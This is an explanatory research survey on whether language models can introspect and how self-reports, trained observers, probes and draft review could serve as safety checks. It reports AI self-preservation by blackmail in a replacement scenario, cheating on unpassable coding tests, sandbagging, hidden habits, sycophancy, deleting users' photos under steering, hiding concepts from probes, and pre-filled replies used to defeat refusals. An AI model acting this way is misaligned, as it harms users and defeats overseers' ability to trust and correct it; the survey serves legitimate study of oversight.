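In this text, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model answers. On control trials, nothing is injected. Since the words are identical in both cases, a model that answers "yes" more often on injection trials must be responding to something internal.

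### Detection in one trial out of five

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the word itself. The order matters because an injection also pushes the model to talk about the concept, and a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

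Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. The production models did not report an injected thought in any of 100 control trials. Their actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but this result rules out guessing.

The success rate depends on using an injection strength and a concept that favour detection. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed its reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

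The explanation in the prompt also helped a great deal. Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections. Injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. An everyday self-check would be closer to this situation, because nobody would know in advance what kind of disturbance to ask about.

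### Early features that suppress a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the computation behind such reports in Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, and traced how an injection affected the answer.

Without an injection, a group of features in the later layers pushes the answer towards "no". An injected vector activates many other features in the layers just after the injection. Each of these responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and together they suppress the features that produce the "no". If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "yes".

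The researchers tested this by changing the "no" features directly. When they reset the features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed levels into runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of them. The features therefore influence the answer, although they are probably not the only thing that does.

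The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma's answer was "yes" in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

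The same training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some detections. Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

This is a large gain in an experiment with many injections, but it would be less useful where they are rare. If one run in 100 contained an injection, then in 10,000 runs the altered model would correctly report 64 injections and falsely report about 720. Removing the refusal direction also makes a model comply with harmful requests more often, so a developer could hardly justify it as a safety measure.

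### The effect of background information

Changing the prompt can have an effect almost as large as changing the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the concept and asked the model about it. The injection had ended by then and the earlier text held no clues, so any evidence had to come from the activations stored from the first exchange.

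The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". Without background information, an injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

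Other results from the same study suggest that the model did not need accurate information about itself. A prompt containing the false claim that the researchers had changed the model's weights worked about as well. The best result, 84% accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection (chance is 50%), came from combining meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

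Better evidence supports the claim that models carry more information than their answers show. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. A developer who looked only at the model's answer would miss most of this signal.

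### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are separate processes, so a model that does both has not necessarily recognised the concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models reported injections at substantial rates and neither gave a false positive, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

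The models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. Qwen did this 4,733 times and guessed "apple" in 74.8% of those cases. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, they should have been related to that concept instead.

Three further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation as though the model had already said it. At one layer this raised correct naming by Qwen from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while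 correct ones could take more than 40.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then name the concept because the continuing injection makes them more likely to mention it. They still count the detection as introspection. A gate could use a warning without reliable content to justify a further check, but not to decide what to look for. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen could pick some concepts from a list of nine. It got "programming" right almost every time but never picked "cats" or "bread".

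### Is the model detecting the injection or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass Lindsey's test without being able to monitor its own state. The only unusual trials in the test are those with altered activations, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything odd.

The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives on ordinary control trials. But both also reported injected thoughts on many of the trials with the strange prompt. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model reliably distinguished manipulated text from manipulated activations.

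Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models can introspect, and they accept that a genuine internal monitor might detect a state without identifying its source. But they object that a simple rule, such as answering "yes" whenever the activations become unusually large, could produce the same reports. The mechanism in Gemma fits such a rule fairly well. The features behind its default "no" are most active when there is no injection, and stronger injections suppress them more. These features respond to the strength of a disturbance, and nothing in the experiment shows that they detect its source.

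Another possibility is that an injection distorts the model's answers in general. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one and found more evidence of distortion. At one of the better settings for detection, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of its coherent replies to another question, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection, so general distortion explains only part of the effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

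Macar and colleagues offer another argument against a simple bias towards "yes". If one direction in the activations produced the "yes", pushing the opposite way should make it less likely. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma detected both injections. A bias along a single direction would not easily explain this result, but a mechanism that reacts to any large disturbance would. The result does not refute the objection by Singh and colleagues, however.

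### A state that affects behaviour but goes unreported

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, studied a state that can change what a model does, which has more bearing on safety than injected nouns such as "bread". Other researchers had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and similar states. They called it a pain direction, though the name does not imply that the models feel anything. When they amplified this direction in models they had fine-tuned, the models often pressed a button that would delete a user's photographs or their own weights.

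Ferrara amplified this direction while models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read and answered a neutral task. The models then had to say whether anything had changed and choose from a list of possible states. Ferrara compared these reports with reports after no intervention and after random disturbances that disrupted the output equally. Ferrara also showed each model its own altered answer without the direction in its activations, to measure how much it could infer from the text alone.

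The tests of the smaller models covered 108 combinations of model, emotion, strength and wording, with 120 trials in each. The model named the emotion with the altered state present but failed to name it from the text alone in only two trials, each in a different combination. Qwen2.5-32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

The information was still present in the activations just before the report, where a linear probe separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state was also strong enough to affect the model's choices. When Ferrara had Qwen2.5-32B choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain direction and in at most 29% under the sadness direction.

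"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state, since the direction made Llama write that it was guilty or worthless, and never that it was hurt. A poor label could explain why a model did not choose "pain" from the list, but not why Qwen reported no change at all. Training to deny feelings is also an incomplete explanation. Ferrara tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the original researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. Under one wording of the question, it reported changes much more often, but it did so just as often when nothing had changed.

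The result was similar when the direction stayed active during the question and the report. At the strength used in the original work, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but it also attributed pain to 38.3% of neutral passages presented as someone else's writing. The intervention affected everything the model wrote, and without this comparison the 37.8% would have looked like introspection. In six of 20 comparisons, however, sadness or fear appeared more often in reports about the model itself than in reports about the passages.

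Ferrara also gave the altered answers to an unaltered copy of each model, presented as someone else's writing. At the highest strength, the unaltered copies, which had only the text, identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on the model. The model whose copy reached 79% had named pain in only 2.2% of its own reports when altered.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an earlier study with the same testing framework, tested eight open models from seven families on more general changes to their computation. None detected the changes better than chance, while a linear probe on the same activations was right in 75% to 95.8% of cases.

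### How strong is the case for introspection?

These negative results are hard to reconcile with the positive ones from some open models. In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December 2026, Shiller repeated several of the experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller gives no final verdict, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the most promising models, and leaves it to the companies that own those models to show that the models differ from the open ones.

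Supporters of introspection can reply that Lindsey's best results came from Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in that study, and that failures in smaller models are weak evidence about more capable ones. They can also cite the evidence that detection is present in the middle layers and suppressed before the answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning they can predict their own responses in ways that outside inference does not explain. But predicting a response is a different ability from noticing a present state, and the paper found that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

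The reply about capability is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments that only Anthropic can repeat. The evidence about suppressed signals is stronger because it comes from open models. It shows that information about an injection exists inside the model, which a probe could also establish, but not that the model uses this information to monitor itself.

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method available to someone else that takes as little computation. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. The stricter definition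 is a useful standard for designing self-checks, because there is no reason to ask the model if a method that takes less computation gives a better answer.

### Noticing words that someone else wrote

An injected vector is artificial, so it matters whether models also monitor states that arise in normal use. They may do this when they recognise a pre-written response, which is text that software inserts into a conversation as though the model had said it. Attackers use such text to draw a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

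Lindsey showed Claude an unrelated sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word such as "bread" as Claude's answer. In the next turn, Claude usually said that the answer had been an accident. Claude could have concluded this just from seeing that the word did not fit, so Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from when it read the sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude then accepted the answer as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the inserted answer, did not have the same effect.

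So Claude's judgement depended partly on its earlier activations, which held something like a plan for the reply. The check was retrospective, but it could still help a system that reviews a draft before sending it. It would not detect an influence that changed both the plan and the reply, because the two would still agree.

### Reporting which answer is dominant

Models can also face a conflict between what they learned in training and what a user tells them. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report the balance between the two. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital. They decoded the activations at each layer and token of the model's reasoning into text and recorded how often "Paris"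 and "New York" appeared. They treated each answer's frequency as the strength of that belief, which they classed as low, medium or high.

They then showed the model 30 questions with these labels, without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to predict the labels for new questions. The test was prospective because the model made its prediction instead of answering the question. The model was right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

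Singh and colleagues showed that this does not require access to the model's state. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors the model stores for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before it processes the names in context. The classifiers never saw the rest of the prompt, but they did as well or better.

| Strength to predict | Llama's own prediction | Classifier with names only | Gemma's own prediction | Classifier with names only |
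|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| False answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifiers could learn from several hundred examples and the models from only 30. It shows that the names contain enough information for the task, but not that the models relied on that information.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two other pieces of evidence. When the two models' labels differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Injecting a representation of the false answer also changed the predictions. Gemma rated that answer's strength as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, although the text was the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection may only have disturbed a calculation based on the names. Each model's advantage in predicting its own labels is harder to dismiss, but it could also arise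 if each model represents familiar and unfamiliar names in its own way. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that only an analysis of the mechanism could settle the question.

### Can models control their activations?

The test with labelled examples comes from neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues adapted it to language models. They labelled sentences according to the model's activations and found the model could learn to predict the labels and, to some extent, shift its activations on request.

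Singh and colleagues re-examined the predictions and again found that the wording of the sentences alone predicted many of the labels. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The models' apparent control over their activations has a similar explanation, since a model can change its activations by changing what it writes about.

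Lindsey reduced this problem by fixing the output. Claude had to copy a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums. Its activations on the copied sentence resembled the vector for aquariums more closely when it was told to think about them than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so the concept did not appear in the output.

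Models can therefore hold a concept in their activations without revealing it in their text. They might also be able to hide a concept from a probe. Lindsey's results are somewhat reassuring, because telling a model not to think about a word usually left more of the concept in its activations than not mentioning the word at all. But the models had not been trained to hide anything and had no probe to evade.

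### What a gate could do with the answer

A system could reasonably run a slower check when a model reports something unusual, because in several experiments such reports were rare when nothing had happened. It could not take a "no" to mean that nothing was wrong, because Opus 4.1 missed about four injections in five under favourable conditions, and Qwen2.5-32B reported no change even while a strong disturbance was altering its choices. Where developers can read the activations, a probe is a better way to detect any state they can name in advance. Training can make self-reports much more accurate, but a model trained this way is no longer noticing its state unaided.

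Even a model that detected every injection might not notice a harmful aim. An injected vector is unrelated to the conversation, and the mechanism in Gemma appears to respond to that kind of sudden disturbance. A harmful aim that came from the user's request or the model's training would fit the conversation and the model's usual activity, so there would be no disturbance to detect. The model would also have to recognise the aim as harmful and report it honestly, and asking it to name an injected noun tests neither ability.

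In the medicine case, the model's tendency to encourage the user comes directly from the prompt, and a friendly reply is normal for a chatbot. The model could therefore correctly answer "no" if asked whether anything unusual was affecting its reply. In the database case, the model has nothing to report because it has never read the rule that deletes the invoices.

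## Can a model be trained to report accurately on itself?

Ordinary training seldom rewards a language model for correct statements about itself, though it does reward correct statements about the world. One obstacle is that nobody can look up a model's motives to check what it says about them. But developers can run the model many times and count how often it does something. A program can then check the model's answer to a question such as "Will the reply open with a greeting?", and training can reward correct answers.

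### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) builds a self-check on this idea. Chat models use markers in the text to separate roles such as user and assistant. The researchers added another role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. A developer can pause a conversation at any point and ask the observer about the assistant. The software keeps this exchange out of the assistant's context, so it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

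The observer and the assistant run on the same weights, so both can use the same computations over the conversation. The roles are separate so that training can reward the observer for accuracy alone, whereas the assistant's training also has other aims.

The first stage of training used 49,900 worked examples. In half of them, the observer received only a user's prompt and had to predict something about the reply, such as its opening phrase. To find the right answers, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions whose answers fitted at least four of them. In the other half, a hidden instruction gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer received the reply but not the instruction, and answered questions about how the assistant had behaved.

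The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the observer could reason before answering. In one task, it learned how often the assistant showed some behaviour and had to predict how often it would do so after a specific change to the prompt. The reward was

r = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted rate and y is the rate in ten fresh replies, adjusted slightly away from 0 and 1. If the behaviour appeared in two of the ten, a prediction of 20% would earn almost 1 and a prediction of 90% about 0.55. In the other task, the observer had to pick out a description of the assistant's reply from among descriptions of other models' replies. Knowing what chatbots usually do was therefore not enough.

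Because the roles share weights, training the observer also changes the assistant. To limit this, the researchers interleaved a third kind of training, on-policy distillation. The model writes replies as the assistant, and training pulls its word probabilities back towards those of the original model.

### Results on finished conversations

The researchers tested the observer on five problems that did not appear in its training:

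- **Sycophancy:** would the assistant have judged a personal dispute differently if the user had not given an opinion? (1,500 conversations)
- **Harm pressure:** did the assistant give an answer it would not normally give because the user announced a dangerous purpose? (146)
- **Reward hacking:** is a coding agent's proposed action an attempt to cheat on its tests? (40)
- **WeirdChat:** did the assistant lie, for example by claiming to be human or to have run code? (400)
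- **Value leakage:** would an irrelevant note, such as one about a bet that benefits a charity, shift the assistant's numerical estimate? (262)

The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. Honesty training, which fine-tunes the assistant on general examples of honest answers, scored 0.864. The external model GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 from the transcript alone, activation oracles scored 0.796, and asking the original assistant scored 0.776.

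All five tests were retrospective, since the observer received a finished reply or proposed action. The reward-hacking test comes closest to a working gate, because the observer chose whether to let a command the agent had written run, pause it for a person or block it. But the commands came from recorded runs, so the test did not measure what would happen if a system acted on the observer's choices.

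The sycophancy test is close to the medicine case. Once the model has written a draft, a gate could use the observer to check whether the advice would have been different if the user had not asked for encouragement. This check needs no list of forbidden content. However, the observer scored 0.863 on the sycophancy test, so it would make many mistakes, and even a correct answer would not show whether the advice was dangerous.

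The next table gives the results for each test. It shows honesty training at its strongest, with an added prompt telling the model to answer through a special honest channel. The last two columns show larger models trained on the observer's examples, which describe Qwen's behaviour.

| Test | Observer | Honesty training and prompt | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
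| Harm pressure | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| WeirdChat | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mean | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

The observer's lead over this version of honesty training comes entirely from the value leakage test. On the other four tests, both average about 0.91. The researchers reasonably left the added prompt out of their main comparison because they had not tuned prompts for the other methods. But a developer who mainly wants to catch lies and cheating might do about as well with honesty training and a good prompt.

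The reinforcement learning also contributed little to the best result, since the first stage alone had reached 0.904. It helped more when the observer reasoned before answering, raising the mean score from 0.719 to 0.823, about level with GLM-5.3. The researchers suspect that reasoning lowers the score because the observer then has to state one rough percentage. Without reasoning, they can read the exact probability the observer assigns to each answer.

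### Do shared weights give privileged access?

The two larger models learned from the same examples but did not share the assistant's weights. The paper's main text reports mean scores of 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron, but its detailed results list Inkling-Small's best run as 0.663, which is below the reported mean. The researchers take the gap between the observer's score and those of the larger models as evidence that the observer has privileged access to the assistant.

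The gap probably overstates that advantage. On WeirdChat, the two trained outsiders scored only 0.627 and 0.562, but GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without this training. Nearly all the evidence must have been in the text, so the trained outsiders' low scores must have some cause other than a lack of internal access. On harm pressure, Inkling-Small beat the observer. The smaller gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 is a stricter comparison, but it mixes the effects of shared weights and training.

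Sharing weights is also different from monitoring the computation behind a particular answer. A model can estimate how it would usually answer a question because it would use the same weights to answer it. The sycophancy and value-leakage tests concern how the assistant would have answered under other conditions, and the observer gained most on these tests over the methods in the main comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the observer may only have learned to model the assistant's behaviour. They suggest manipulating the assistant's internal states, as in concept injection, to test whether the observer can report them.

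A gate could use an accurate answer in either case. The difference would matter if something disturbed a single run, because an observer relying on the assistant's usual behaviour could miss the disturbance.

### Predicting a reply that does not exist yet

In a separate test in the paper's appendix, each method had to predict features of a reply from the user's prompt alone. It answered multiple-choice questions, 489 in total, about the reply's topic, opening words, degree of commitment, main example and format. The researchers sampled actual replies to determine the correct answers.

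| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% |
| Observer | 63% |
| Asking the assistant | 58% |
| Asking the same model about the transcript | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48% |
| Larger model trained as observer | 43% |

The activation oracle did best on this test, although it did much worse than the observer on finished conversations. It had an advantage because a fifth of its training consisted of predicting replies of this kind and the test questions came from the same earlier project. But half of the observer's first-stage training examples were also predictions.

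This result is the most directly relevant to a check before the first token, but it is modest. None of the questions were about whether the reply would be harmful, dishonest or bad for the user. A model that can predict that its joke will begin without a greeting may not be able to predict that its reply about medication will leave out a warning.

### Did the assistant stay the same?

Distillation mostly worked by the usual measures of ability. Without reasoning, the assistant's score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

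The assistant's behaviour changed more than these scores suggest. The researchers gave the trained assistant 120 of the original training prompts and checked whether the observer's training answers still described its replies. Only 70% of the answers about future behaviour and 34% of those about hidden traits still did. Some mismatch is expected because each hidden-trait answer described one particular reply. But the replies had also become shorter, with the median falling from 462 to 314 words on the hidden-trait prompts.

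The drift matters because the main tests used conversations from the original assistant, before the observer was trained. When the researchers generated new conversations with the trained assistant, the observer's mean AUROC was 0.899, so the drift reduced its accuracy only slightly. A developer would still have to accept a somewhat different assistant or run the original one alongside the observer.

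As a side effect, the training improved every monitoring method on average. The mean AUROC from asking the assistant directly about its behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues that training a model to match concise explanations of itself should make it more predictable, which may partly explain the improvement. The experiments do not show whether the assistant's behaviour became more obvious, its self-reports improved or its activations became easier to decode.

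The study covers only one model, and its reward-hacking result rests on 20 examples of cheating and 20 of acceptable behaviour. The researchers turned off reasoning in the test conversations to make monitoring harder, so they could not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning. They also did not test models trained to hide an objective. Training that made the assistant deceptive might make the observer deceptive too.

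### Confessions

In OpenAI's confessions, a simpler kind of trained report, the assistant learns to admit misbehaviour in its own voice after it has answered. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* argues that this trains one kind of report, while an observer can answer many kinds of question. It also argues that an honest confession is still limited by what the model knows about itself. A model that is sincerely mistaken about what it did would not confess to it.

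The study also tested whether a separate role is necessary. After similar training, the assistant answered in the first person with a mean AUROC of 0.877, compared with the observer's 0.907. The difference favours a separate role, although the two training procedures were not identical. A confession could still work as a check if the system held back its answer until the confession was complete, but it could not stop a reply that the user had already read.

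### Reports about habits

Some trained reports describe a model's general habits rather than any single answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known habit, such as introducing mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own habit when asked. They first train the adapter on correct descriptions, then train it further to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

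The adapter is meant to work on models with unfamiliar habits. The researchers tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with a hidden habit and training that discourages admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model using one auditing tool and made ten guesses about the habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

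The adapter also led to a correct description at least once for seven of nine models that had been secretly trained to answer encrypted harmful requests. The descriptions mentioned the models' willingness to help with harmful requests but never the encryption.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It often describes the habits it learned about even when a model doesn't have them. In a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, 33.0% of reports from two sandbagging models mentioned something like it, as did 15.8% of reports from models that were not sandbagging. Another model had 52 known habits that exploited errors in its reward system. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never said that their aim was to score well with that system.

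Even a very small adapter worked fairly well. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the information and needed only a little training to report it. They do not claim that the reports are introspection in the strict sense.

These reports aren't tied to a particular answer, so a gate cannot use them to determine whether to release a draft. They could be useful before a model is deployed. If the adapter reported that a model introduced spelling mistakes, developers could test for that and build a check for it.

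### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Researchers have also tested whether a model can report a general change in its behaviour without being trained to do so. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly across many topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

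At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful. Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and 0.62 in their own ratings.

The results after the reversal are more worrying. The trivia models' self-ratings fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness measure used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Even so, the smaller models' self-ratings suggested a fuller recovery than their behaviour did, and a developer who relied on those ratings might have released the models too early.

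Some of the high ratings also have a simpler possible explanation. A model trained to give wrong trivia answers may also give wrong answers about itself, so a model that has always described itself as harmless may now call itself harmful. This would fit the trivia models' higher self-ratings, though the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful than before.

Harmful fine-tuning can also damage the self-knowledge that a reliable self-rating would need. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked similarly misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer correctly. In nearly all cases, the models' ability to recognise their own writing also fell to about chance.

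As with the adapters, these ratings describe a general tendency, so they might be a reason to audit a newly fine-tuned model, but they could not show which of its replies to stop.

### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

A model's behaviour can also change within a single task. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They derived a vector for each emotion by subtracting average activations, much as in concept injection, and removed variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. Each vector can be used as a probe or added to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

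In one test, an AI assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the desperation vector at 5% of the activations' usual size raised this to 72%, and adding the calm vector at the same strength reduced it to zero. The researchers used an early version because the finished model too often recognised the scenario as a test.

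In a second experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the desperation vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one such run, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor looking for emotional language would have missed the change.

Vectors for positive emotions had a different risk. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and subtracting it made the model harsher. So in the medicine case, a high "loving" reading might be a reason to check the draft more closely. But the vector also became active in response to all dozen emotional prompts, including harmless ones about a child's first steps and a wedding anniversary.

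Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the patterns affect Claude's output without causing the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in living things. Either way, the patterns affect behaviour, which is what matters for a safety check.

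### Showing a model its own readings

*Leveraging Introspection for Alignment* (Schachter, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum by a personal-development coach, proposes giving these readings back to the model. In this setup, which Schachter calls a "mood ring", a monitor would track the emotion vectors while the model reasons and add notes to the reasoning, such as "You were feeling desperate when you wrote this", perhaps with advice. The model would read each note before continuing and could reconsider its plan.

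A later update moves the first reading earlier. The monitor would measure the activations while the model reads the user's message, then insert its report before the model begins to reply. In the first version, the monitor checks a plan that is already partly written. The blackmail experiments give some support for an early reading. Across six versions of the scenario, the desperation vector tended to be more active just before the reply in the versions that most often led to blackmail.

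The proposal does not depend on the model noticing its own state, which is sensible given the evidence. Ferrara examined runs in which a model chose a harmful option while its "pain" direction was amplified. When asked afterwards about its state, the model named pain in 5.8% of cases with the direction still amplified and in 15.2% when it read the same transcript without amplification, so the amplification made an accurate report less likely.

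Schachter argues that the notes would work with the model because the decision remains the model's own. That might give a model less reason to evade the monitor. It also means the check can't stop the model by itself, and Schachter concedes that a model might read the note and carry on. A gate could use the same reading to pause the task or call a person, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their probes this way.

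The notes could also attribute someone else's emotion to the model, because the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. In the blackmail scenario, activation of the desperation vector rose sharply when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. A note describing the model as desperate at that point would have been misleading.

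No published experiment appears to have tested the proposal. Schachter described the effect of such notes on behaviour as "unclaimed territory". The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from systems that use a probe to decide when a model should revise its work. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a probe detected likely errors when models counted objects in images. Asking for a correction in those cases improved accuracy on all four test sets, by 16 percentage points on one. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used a probe in a similar way on written reasoning and concluded that the probe could diagnose errors but not help repair them, because the model revised its work with the same flawed computation. Both studies dealt with mistakes, but a model considering blackmail may have reasoned without error, and the note would have to change what it chooses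 to do.

A direct test would have to compare accurate notes with false ones and with a neutral reminder to reconsider, because any note might reduce blackmail by prompting the model to stop and think or by revealing that someone is monitoring it. If all three reduced blackmail equally, the emotion readings would not be contributing to the reduction.

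## How does a model review a draft before sending it?

A system can also check a model's words instead of its internal state. In the simplest review, the model rereads its finished draft and fixes any problems before sending it. The model can also consider the rules before answering, or a monitor can interrupt the answer as the model writes it.

### Draft, critique and revise

In the medicine case, a review of the finished draft would go like this:

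1. The model drafts a reply that congratulates the user on feeling well and on taking charge of their health.
2. The system gives the model the conversation and the draft, and asks what could go wrong if the user followed the advice. The model answers that the draft encourages someone to stop a prescribed medicine, doesn't ask which medicine it is, and doesn't mention that some are dangerous to stop abruptly.
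3. The model rewrites the draft to deal with these points. The new reply is still warm, but it asks the user to call their doctor or a pharmacist before stopping.
4. The system sends the new version or asks for another critique. It needs a rule for when to stop, because a model will usually find some fault if the prompt asks for one.

The result depends heavily on the question in step 2. If the question were only whether the draft contained prohibited content, the correct answer could be no.

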